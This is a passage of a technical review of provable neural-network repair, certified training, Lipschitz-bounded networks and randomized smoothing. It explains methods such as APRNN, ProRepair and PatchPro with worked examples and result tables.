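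Such conflicts can't occur if no image's features are a weighted combination of the others' with weights that add up to 1, because the last layer can then give each image any scores. With 768 features, this condition can hold for at most 769 images. With more images, whether a solution exists depends on how well the earlier layers already separate the classes.

In hidden layers, the fixed activation pattern adds further conflicts. PRDNN could repair the ACAS Xu slices only in the last layer, because the programs for all the other layers had no solution. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the fixed pattern as a main weakness of these methods, particularly when a repair has to satisfy many properties at once. With APRNN, a user can try another layer, pattern or division of the input set, but may not know whether any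 will work.

A program that reports failure is still better than one that returns a wrong repair. Tao and colleagues found that the REASSURE tool returns an incorrect network without warning when two listed images in the same linear region need contradictory corrections.

### Lists of images

Point-wise programs reach large classifiers because a listed image enters them as fixed numbers. The computer runs the image through the early layers once, and the program contains only the layer under repair and the few that follow. Neither the number of pixels nor the number of linear regions in the early layers matters. The largest point-wise repairs used different photographs and numbers of classes, so they show each method's reach rather than a ranking:

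| Method | What changes | Largest classifier | Images | Time | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | One layer of the value channel | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million weights | 752 | 8 minutes | 5.3 |
| APRNN | One layer and later biases | VGG19, 143.7 million | 50 | 61 minutes | 0.7 |
| REASSURE | Nothing, but adds patches | AlexNet, about 60 million | 50 | – | 1.8 |
| PRoViT | Part of the last layer | ViT-L/32, about 300 million | 10,000 | 52 minutes | 0.02 |

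The guarantee is modest, though, because anyone can check a finite list of images by running the network on them. Fine-tuning until the network classifies every listed image correctly gives the same assurance. The solver adds either a minimal change or a proof that no change to the layer would correct them all. Tao and colleagues also tested a lookup table, which stores the right answers for the listed images and leaves the network unchanged. It "repaired" 100 digits in less than a second without reducing accuracy, but it didn't help with any other image.

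A useful repair therefore has to improve accuracy on other images too, and the evidence for that is only statistical. After APRNN repaired VGG19 on 50 fogged photographs, accuracy on the same photographs with thicker or thinner fog rose by 23 points, but the network still mislabelled many of them.

Repairing a network over polytopes between images extends the guarantee a little. Tao and colleagues rotated each of five fogged digits to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees and used each digit's seven versions as the corners of a polytope. APRNN took 59 seconds to guarantee the right label for every blend of a digit's seven versions. But blending two rotated digits overlays them, which usually doesn't produce the digit at an angle in between. When the researchers rotated the same five digits in steps of one degree, the repaired network labelled 99.3% of the images correctly. The images it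 mislabelled were outside the guarantee.

### The cost of sixteen pixels

Those polytopes were quick to repair because each had only seven corners, whereas the box for local robustness has 2^d corners if d pixels may vary. Tao and colleagues tested how many pixels APRNN could handle on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, letting each chosen pixel change by up to 0.1. With 16 pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds, or 3.7 hours. Accuracy on other digits fell by less than half a percentage point, so the obstacle was running time rather than the quality of the repair.

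The program is large because every corner adds its own constraints. Holding 100 units of the first layer to one pattern at 65,536 corners takes about 6.6 million inequalities, each with up to 784 weights and a bias, for as many as 5.1 billion coefficients. Ma and colleagues put the total at over a billion and say the program takes more than 10,000 seconds of computing and 200 gigabytes of memory. Each additional pixel roughly doubles the size of the program.

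Duality, a standard technique for linear programs, can remove the need to list the corners. Suppose that c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d must not exceed H for any inputs between 0 and 1, where the c's are unknown. The largest value of the sum is the total of all positive c's. The program can express this with one new variable pᵢ per input. Each pᵢ must be at least 0 and at least cᵢ, and the sum of the p's must not exceed H. For 16 inputs, that is 33 inequalities instead of one for each of the 65,536 corners. Fu and Li use duality to compute a correction for a region with hundreds of dimensions without listing its corners.

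This works within one linear region. Applied to APRNN's constraints, it would shrink the program, but each unit would still have to stay either on or off across the whole box. With a larger box, the repair would have to force more units into a single state and would preserve less of the original function. Tao and colleagues leave repair with polytopes described by inequalities to future work.

### Bounds that depend on the new weights

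A solver can avoid both the corners and the fixed pattern by working with bounds, as verifiers do. But the weights are unknown in a repair, so the bounds must be formulas in those weights. For a hidden unit whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, an upper bound t on the output must be at least 0 and at least the bias plus the sum of the p's from the duality example, with the unit's weights replacing the c's. These conditions are linear in the new weights, and they hold whether the unit is on for all, some or none of the inputs in the box.

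*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) develops this idea into a method called PREPARED. It looks for new weights close to the old ones such that the bounds, and therefore all true outputs, meet the requirement.

The bounds over-approximate the outputs, so they have to be tight. Suppose a repair of the two-input network can only scale both output weights by the same factor, and the output must not exceed 1. The true maximum is 2, so a factor of 1/2 is enough. The linear relaxation's upper bound of 3 requires a factor of 1/3, and the interval bound of 4 requires 1/4. With looser bounds, the solver has to change the network more than necessary or finds no solution. Yang and colleagues suspected that this effect caused ART's loss of accuracy on ACAS Xu.

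Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to edit networks from the verification competition so that they provably satisfied competition properties they had previously violated. They also used it to edit CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers for local robustness, a property whose boxes APRNN cannot handle, and to edit a language model that classifies the sentiment of text. Solver-based repair with a region-wise guarantee is therefore possible for image classifiers of moderate size, but the guarantee covers only regions around chosen photographs.

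Tao and Thakur's later method, ProGrad, constrains a network's gradients, which describe how strongly the output responds to each input. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks including ResNets for full-size photographs and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. For the photographs, the constraints apply to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. These constraints can make a classifier's explanation meet a requirement, but they do not guarantee that its label stays the same when pixels change.

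## Can verifiers guide repair by gradient descent?

Unlike a solver, a repair loop that alternates between a verifier and training doesn't guarantee a minimal change and can't prove that no repair exists. But it can adjust many layers at once and doesn't require choosing in advance which units are on.

### Does the loop end?

Each round of training can create new violations, so the loop might go on forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter study this question in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. Let g(θ, x) measure how far the output for input x is inside the allowed set when the weights are θ, with a negative value for a violation. The full repair problem is

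minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in I

where J is a training loss. Because I contains infinitely many inputs, this problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces it with a series of problems that have finitely many, one for each counterexample found so far.

Whether the loop ends depends partly on which counterexample the verifier returns. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, the output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and θ starts at 0. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the smallest correction sets θ to 1 and the loop ends after one round. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might return x = 0.5, and the smallest correction then sets θ to 0.5. The next counterexamples might be 0.75 and then 0.875, and if this pattern continues, θ never reaches 1.

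Boetius and colleagues proved the following results, the first under mild assumptions about the property:

| Model | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or single ReLU unit | The worst | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded input set | The worst | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded input set | The worst | No |
| Any of these | Any violation | No |

Safety properties for images have bounded input sets, and whether the repair loop always ends for such sets is still an open question. It ended in every experiment, including those on MNIST and ACAS Xu networks. Stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall, although searching for the worst one often saved rounds of training. Some attacks, which find violations quickly but cannot prove that there are none, also made repair considerably faster.

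Correcting each violation by a margin helps the loop end. In the example, if training overshoots each correction by 0.01, the loop ends after six rounds. More generally, suppose training corrects all the counterexamples found so far by a margin of at least m, and no network in the loop changes its output by more than L per unit of distance. Every new counterexample must then be more than m/L away from all the earlier ones. A bounded input set has room for only finitely many such points, so the loop must end, but the number of points may be far too large for this guarantee to be useful. If the input set is a box with sides longer than m/L, its corners alone are far enough apart, and a box around a CIFAR-10 image has about 6 × 10^924 corners.

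### Changing the features instead of the classifier

ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, is a repair loop of this kind. It divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into scores. The classifier contains only the last one or two layers of activation units. ProRepair retrains only the extractor.

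Solver-based methods usually change later layers, since changing an early layer could switch units on or off in all the layers after it. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why these methods lose accuracy, because changing the classifier alters which features lead to which label and so affects every image. In one of their tests, an APRNN repair near the end of the network lowered accuracy by about 40 points, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5.

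To repair a single image, ProRepair first searches for a small box of features that all give the correct label. It starts with a box of radius r around the image's current features and uses bound propagation to compute a linear lower bound on the margin of the correct label over each rival. If the bound for any rival falls below zero somewhere in the box, ProRepair moves the centre to the corner where the sum of the bounds for all such rivals is highest. This step needs no solver, because each feature moves up or down by r according to the sign of its slope in that sum.

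Suppose a picture of a cat has the features h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and the classifier uses h₁ as the cat score and h₂ as the dog score. With r = 0.1, the centre moves from (2, 3) to (2.1, 2.9), then to (2.2, 2.8), and reaches (2.6, 2.4) after six moves. In the box around this point, h₁ is at least 2.5 and h₂ is at most 2.5, so the dog score never exceeds the cat score and the search ends.

Gradient descent then adjusts the extractor to bring the picture's features closer to the centre of the box. If the features come within r of the centre, the label is guaranteed to be correct. Ma and colleagues aim for the centre because training towards the nearest point of the box could stall just outside the box. When they replaced the box with a single target point found by gradient descent, the repair preserved accuracy about as well but corrected fewer images that were not on the list.

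The training loss contains only the images to be repaired, so ProRepair needs no other data. But the loss therefore has no term to preserve the network's behaviour on other images. Only the fixed classifier and the small number of training steps limit changes to the labels the network gives them.

### Repairing a whole box of images

For a region-wise repair, ProRepair propagates bounds through the entire network and picks the input where they indicate the worst violation. It runs the network on this input and, if the violation is real, treats the input as a single-image repair. In the two-input network with the property y ≤ 1, the linear upper bound on y is x₁ + 2. This bound is highest at x₁ = 1, where the true output is 2, so the violation is real.

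After training, the program computes the bounds again. If they prove the property, it returns the network. Otherwise, it cuts each undecided box in half along the input with the highest refine score:

refine score of input i = width of the box along i × sum of the absolute slopes for i

The sum runs over the constraints that the bounds have not yet settled. In the two-input network, x₁ has width 2 and slope 1, so it scores 2, and x₂ has slope 0, so it scores 0. The program therefore splits the square at x₁ = 0. Both halves get tighter bounds, and each can yield its own counterexample in the next round.

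ProRepair returns a network only when the bounds prove the property on every box. Together the boxes cover the original input set, so the returned network is safe on the whole set if the verifier is sound and rounding errors do not matter. After each round of training, the program has to check every box again, including those where it had already proved the property.

The procedure can also fail if the search for a feature box or the training uses up its allotted steps, or if the number of input boxes exceeds 10,000. Every unsuccessful round adds at least one box, so the procedure always ends, with or without a repair. Ma and colleagues calculate that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. They treat the limits on steps and boxes as constants, so this is the time to either succeed or give up.

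ProRepair can reject a network that is already safe. Halving both hidden units' weights in the two-input network makes its highest output exactly 1, the most the property allows. But, as with y ≤ 2 in the original network, cutting boxes in half never proves the property. The program finds no real violation to train on and keeps cutting until it reaches its limit. If the highest output were 0.98, a square with sides of 0.08 at the corner (1, 1) would be small enough for a proof.

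Cutting boxes in half helps much less on images. When both halves of every box remain undecided, the number of boxes doubles each round, and the program reaches its limit after 13 rounds. Each box is then narrower in at most 13 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs, so the proof has to come mainly from tight bounds on nearly the full box.

### Up to 160 varying inputs

Ma and colleagues first compared ProRepair with APRNN on single boxes around images that the network got wrong, repeating each test with 20 random images. Pixel values could change by 0.1 on MNIST and by 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With 16 varying pixels on MNIST, ProRepair finished in under a second. APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average, failed twice and lowered accuracy by as much as 20.13 points. Tao and colleagues had reported a loss of less than half a point for their own 16-pixel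 repair, so the damage seems to vary greatly between images.

On CIFAR-10, ProRepair took less than a second and lowered accuracy by 1.08 points. On the traffic signs, it took up to 3 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2 points. APRNN lowered accuracy by about 8 to 9 points on these data sets with only eight or nine varying inputs, and failed when there were more.

The claim that ProRepair handles "18 times" as many dimensions as APRNN comes from CIFAR-10, where ProRepair was tested with 160 varying inputs and APRNN's limit was 9. With 160 inputs varying, ProRepair repaired 41 of 50 boxes, in about two seconds each. A full image has 3,072 inputs, so 160 is only 5% of them. The experiment also varied the first non-zero values in the image rather than the ones that affect the label most. If the program stores all the red values first, row by row, as is common, 160 values cover only the red component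 of the top five rows.

Accuracy after repair was almost the same for 20 inputs (76.27%) as for 160 (76.25%). Correcting the classification of the photograph itself may have left little else to repair in the box around it.

The failures come mainly from the verifier. Ma and colleagues repeated the repairs with three kinds of bounds, from loosest to tightest: interval bounds, linear bounds computed forwards from the input, and the bounds ProRepair normally uses. The table shows how many of 50 boxes each version repaired.

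| Varying inputs | Interval bounds | Forward linear bounds | ProRepair's usual bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 22 | 48 | 49 |
| 120 | 6 | 45 | 48 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 boxes in which all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could vary, but only by 0.001. Grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, so the original is the only 8-bit image in each box. For 8-bit images, the guarantee is therefore no stronger than a point-wise repair's.

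When a repair had to cover several boxes at once, APRNN could handle at most 5 varying inputs on CIFAR-10 and 11 on MNIST. ProRepair still lost almost no accuracy, but it is limited to 10,000 boxes, so it cannot start a repair with one box for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Raising the limit to allow this would mean verifying at least 50,000 boxes after every round of training.

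### The second collision-avoidance property

ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks tested on the second property, in an average of 4.4 seconds, while APRNN repaired eight. Bound propagation worked poorly on some cases, so Ma and colleagues added a complete verifier, which ProRepair called when the number of boxes reached 100 and again each time it doubled. Cutting the input region into boxes works well here because the networks have only five inputs, and the repairs ended with 22 to 445 boxes.

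The refine score contributed to this result. When the program always cut the widest input instead, it repaired 34 networks and needed 358 boxes on average, up from 150.

The comparison with APRNN is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues gave the method just over 500 pieces of the input set, whereas Tao and colleagues used 27,600 when they repaired network N29 for five properties. A finer division might have prevented some of the failures.

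More importantly, unlike Yang and colleagues, who tested random inputs, Ma and colleagues did not measure how much the repairs changed the networks' other advice. So it is unclear whether ProRepair's fast repairs made good advice elsewhere worse. The experiment also required the networks to satisfy only the second property, and a repaired network could therefore violate another.

### Removing backdoors with 50 images

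The point-wise tests used larger networks. Most of these tests concerned backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding altered images with false labels to the training data. The network then behaves normally unless an image contains the attacker's trigger, such as a white square in one corner. Ma and colleagues gave each method 50 images with the trigger and their correct labels.

They included two methods that offer no guarantee. SEAM makes the network forget the backdoor and then retrains it, and I-REPAIR locates the weights that seem responsible and fine-tunes them. Both also received 1% of the clean training data. These are the results for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger:

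| Method | Listed images corrected | Accuracy on clean images | Other triggered images labelled correctly | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 93.6% | 12.1% | – |
| ProRepair | 100% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 1.2 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 92.4% | 36.6% | 5,617 |
| APRNN | 100% | 92.9% | 30.2% | 1,748 |
| I-REPAIR | 78% | 84.8% | 57.0% | 3.6 |
| SEAM | 96% | 44.0% | 41.3% | 6.6 |

ProRepair was much faster than the solvers and removed most of the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy more than they did on this network. Across 24 combinations of network, data set and trigger, it reduced accuracy by 1.9 points on average, and the repaired networks labelled about 73% of the other triggered images correctly. The result was much worse when the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 repaired against this trigger still mislabelled about two thirds of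 the other triggered images.

Repair using 50 examples restored the correct label on many images, which is impressive, but the guarantee covers only the 50 listed images. The improvement on other images is a statistical result.

Ma and colleagues also tested ProRepair on damaged digits, using 100 digits to repair a six-layer network for each of 15 kinds of damage. Average accuracy on other digits with the same damage rose from 75.3% to 88.1%, compared with 80.3% for APRNN and 76.7% for PRDNN. Accuracy rose most for fog, from 23.2% to 81.9%. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 0.7 points.

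Bound propagation also works with smooth units, so ProRepair can repair networks that solvers handle badly. In tests that were also point-wise, it corrected all the listed images in networks with GELU and tanh units in about a second.

### Patches that depend on a lookup

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, train small extra networks, called patches, instead of changing the original one. Their method, PatchPro (AdvRepair in an earlier version), stores a list of photographs and trains one patch for the box around each. If a new image lies in one of these boxes, the program adds the output of that box's patch to the original network's scores.

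A verifier supplies the loss for training a patch. For each incorrect label, bound propagation gives an upper bound on that label's score minus the correct label's score, and the loss is the sum of the positive bounds. When the loss reaches zero, the property is proved for the whole box. If training stalls, the program splits the box in half and continues, much as ProRepair does.

On MNIST, Chi and colleagues repaired up to 1,000 boxes at once, with all 784 pixels free to change by as much as 0.3. The repair succeeded for every box, took at most about 21 minutes and did not lower accuracy. These boxes are far larger than any that ProRepair repaired.

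The task is also far easier because the program is given the correct label for each box. A patch could add a large constant to that label's score regardless of the image. Scores on a bounded box are bounded, so a large enough constant always gives a proof, as long as boxes with different labels do not overlap. The result is a lookup table that covers boxes instead of single points. It guarantees the correct label on the listed boxes but does not fix the fault in the original network.

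A further test supports this reading. When Chi and colleagues trained one patch for all the listed CIFAR-10 images, it corrected only 8% to 18% of the attacked images, hardly better than guessing among ten labels. With separate patches, the program corrected all of them, because choosing the patch amounts to choosing the label.

PatchPro suits ACAS Xu better because the property itself defines a single box. One patch per network repaired the second property in all 35 networks tested, in about 21 seconds each. The patch is inactive outside the box, so it cannot change the advice there. PatchPro changed the advice on none of 5,000 test inputs, whereas PRDNN's repairs of the same property changed it on 88.8% of them on average.

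Chi and colleagues also claim that the patches protect images outside the listed boxes. For a new image, the program adds all the patches trained for the label that the original network predicts. In their tests on 10,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the repaired VGG19 withstood a strong standard attack on 93.4% and the repaired ResNet18 on 88.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, two larger repaired networks withstood it on 64.4% and 68.2% of images.

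Each of these figures equals the network's accuracy on clean photographs and stays the same regardless of how many patches the program trained or how large the attack was. This is because the program chose the patches by looking at the clean photograph, then kept them for every attacked version of it. A program that recorded the label of the clean photograph and repeated it for every altered copy would get the same score.

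A classifier in use receives only the altered image. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat so that the original network classifies it as a dog, the program will add the patches for "dog", which push the scores further in the wrong direction. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate detector to recognise attacked images and recover their labels, and they acknowledge that the repair may fail when the network misclassifies the input. Their experiment therefore does not show that the patches protect new images against an attacker.

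The repairs of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks have no proof either. To save computation, the patches work on features from a late layer. The program attacks each photograph many times and draws a box around the resulting features. The verifier examines only this box, but an untried attack could produce features outside it.

The same experiments show that point-wise repair gives little protection against new attacks. APRNN corrected the classification of every attacked CIFAR-10 image it was given, up to 1,000 images. But when Chi and colleagues attacked the repaired networks again, starting from the same photographs, the new attack succeeded on every one.

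### Repairs without a proof

Repair methods that don't use a verifier aren't limited to networks small enough to verify. They usually look for the parts of a network that seem responsible for its errors, change them, and measure whether the network improves.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) changes the activity of a network's units and leaves the weights unchanged. It records how information flows through the network on clean and attacked inputs, and represents each run as a graph with units as nodes and weights as edges. A second network, trained on these graphs, helps identify the nodes and edges that distinguish the two kinds of run. *DeepProv* then tries switching off or adjusting these parts, and tests whether the network resists attacks better and still does its normal job.

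Ben Hmida and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify images or detect malware, including ResNets. Changing a single layer in this way raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. In some cases, switching off one unit improved it by 20%. The method only has to run the original network and train the second network, so it does not depend on tight bounds for the whole network.

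Other methods search for better weights. In a transformer, for example, a program can rank the feed-forward weights by how closely they are connected to the errors, then try changes with an evolutionary search. This doesn't need linear regions or bounds on the attention layers, which are especially hard for verifiers to handle.

None of these methods guarantees even that the listed errors will disappear. In the 24 backdoor tests by Ma and colleagues, I-REPAIR corrected all 50 listed images in one test and none in five. CARE looks for the units that cause an error. In tests by Chi and colleagues, it corrected an average of 96% of the listed ACAS Xu violations, but none of the attacked images on their CIFAR-10 ResNet18.

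Higher accuracy under attack is also weaker evidence than a proof, because a new attack may find violations that the tested attacks missed. An engineer can run a verifier on the repaired network, but these repairs do nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds, so it may well return "unknown" on a large classifier.

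## Can certified training and smoothing take the place of repair?

Repair starts from a known fault and ends with a proof that the fault is gone. Certified training, Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing instead aim for a classifier whose label provably stays the same for images close to as many photographs as possible, even when every pixel may change. They work on larger networks than region-wise repair does, but they retrain, replace or wrap the classifier, and they give no guarantee for a particular photograph until someone checks it.

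### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training photograph. To make a network robust, training should lower the largest loss anywhere in a box around the photograph. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the input it finds. The loss on that input is a lower bound on the worst loss, because the attack may have missed a worse input. Certified training uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the worst loss.

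The simplest version uses interval bounds. For each rival label i, let bᵢ be the guaranteed lower bound on the correct label's margin over i, for all inputs in the box. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the loss is the usual cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the actual margins:

L_IBP = ln(1 + sum over all rival labels i of exp(−bᵢ))

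Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a lead of 2 on the original photograph. The smallest lead anywhere in the box is 0.5, but interval bounds show only that the lead is at least −1. The ordinary loss is then 0.13, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and L_IBP is 1.31. Training continues to push the bound up even though the network is already robust on this box. Once L_IBP falls below ln 2, about 0.69, every bᵢ must be positive, which proves the property.

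The loss also keeps weights small during training, which makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Smaller weights narrow the intervals, because the interval for a weighted sum extends on either side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If every pixel value may change by 2/255, a unit that adds up 3,072 values with weights of 1 or −1 has an interval that extends about 24 on either side.

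Starting with the full box makes training unstable, so programs begin with the photographs alone and gradually widen the boxes. ART, which repaired ACAS Xu networks, also trains on over-approximated outputs.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though they prove more images robust on a given network. They trained the same small MNIST network with each of five relaxations, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3. The tightness score below measures how much each relaxation can prove about an ordinary network, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

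| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at uncertain units) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, intervals inside | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would give at least as many provable images as training with intervals, because hBox is strictly tighter. The difficulty must therefore lie in gradient descent, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that affect it.

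CROWN's lower bound is not continuous in the network's weights. CROWN chooses the lower line for an uncertain unit by comparing the two ends of its range, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the line and make the bound jump. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is max(0, x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w is 0 or less, CROWN uses the line 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses the line x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0. The gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect it. Interval bounds give 1 for every w in this range.

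The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ multiply and divide by the ends of each unit's range at every layer, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials. For three hidden layers of 100 units, the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 18 million. Gradient descent can get stuck in the many local minima of such a function.

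Intervals gave the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of network and data set. The explanation fits these results, but the experiments could not measure how much each property contributes. Changing a relaxation to improve one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also supports the explanation. Its method averages the loss over random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and small dips. With this change, tight relaxations outperformed the leading methods on the same architecture in many settings, so tightness itself was not the problem.

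### Mixing attacks with bounds

The leading methods keep interval bounds but give them less influence. MTL-IBP computes both an attack loss and an interval loss and minimises

(1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input the attack found. TAPS divides the network in two, propagates intervals through the first part, and attacks the second.

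These losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so they no longer prove anything. A complete verifier provides the proof after training, as it does in a repair loop.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with a comparison to a second, adversarially trained network, the teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a student network to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the clean images, and adds the interval loss. On Tiny ImageNet, they varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

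A single pair of scores can mislead, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore searched for the best trade-offs with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and improved on nearly all published results. The table shows the highest certified accuracies from 2026 for ReLU networks, including a network that Kaulen trained for the verification competition.

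| Images | Largest change per value | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Competition network | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned by search | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Some of these figures are probably a little too high. Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, every CIFAR-10 trade-off got worse.

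Progress has almost stopped at a radius of 8/255. Plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 35.35% certified accuracy with careful tuning, half a point below AD-CERT. Better verifiers would hardly help at this radius, because the limit is the network's own robustness. For the AD-CERT network, a strong set of attacks failed on 36.69% of images, and all but 0.85 points of that share is already certified.

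### Networks with a limited slope

A network can also be built to limit how quickly its scores change as the image changes. It is L-Lipschitz if changing the image by a distance r changes the list of scores by a distance of at most L·r. Distance here usually means the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The boxes used so far limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single change.

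With a known L, the margin between the two highest scores gives a certified radius. The quickest way to close a margin m is to lower the top score and raise its closest rival by the same amount t. This closes the gap by 2t and moves the list of scores by a distance of √2·t. A change of length r to the image moves the scores by at most L·r, so it can close the gap by at most √2·L·r. The label therefore stays the same as long as

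r < m / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. One run of the network gives the scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary ResNet-56 that classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, yet its prediction changes within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

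The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on L. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For ordinary networks the product is usually far larger than L, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve all lengths. Each of the ten layers in the earlier example, which turns a and b into a + b and a − b, is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so the product of their constants is exact.

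Researchers can keep the layers close to orthogonal in three ways. The first is to add a penalty to the loss, which makes the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second is to compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal one. The third is to make each training step move from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third. It has no convolutions, and mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down, which also preserves lengths. This makes training efficient enough for networks with one to two billion weights.

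Training must also produce large margins. A suitable loss is zero when the margin exceeds √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify, and grows as the margin falls below that.

| Images | Radius (Euclidean) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
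| ImageNet, full-size photographs | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, full-size photographs | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The earlier Lipschitz-bounded network that Hu and colleagues list reached 14.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1. LipNeXt kept improving on ImageNet as its size increased, but on CIFAR-10 the larger versions needed extra images from a generative model to avoid overfitting. According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

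These scores are not comparable with those for boxes, because a Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 and a box with a limit of 2/255 each include images that the other excludes. The ball lets one pixel value change by 36 grey levels, while the box allows only 2. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, the ball lets each change by only 0.65 of a level. The box still allows 2, which puts its corners 111/255 from its centre.

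Lipschitz limits can also measure distance as the largest change to any single input value. SortNet, an older network of this kind, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. This is still the best result at that radius in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

The certificate is sound only if the computed L is not too small. The power method, a common way to find a layer's largest stretch, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found flaws in the program for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found counterexamples within that distance. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic and approximates its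 steps between orthogonal matrices, then corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data, so its guarantee also depends on rounding.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing puts no conditions on the network's structure. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs an existing network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote keeps its label for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

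R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1.

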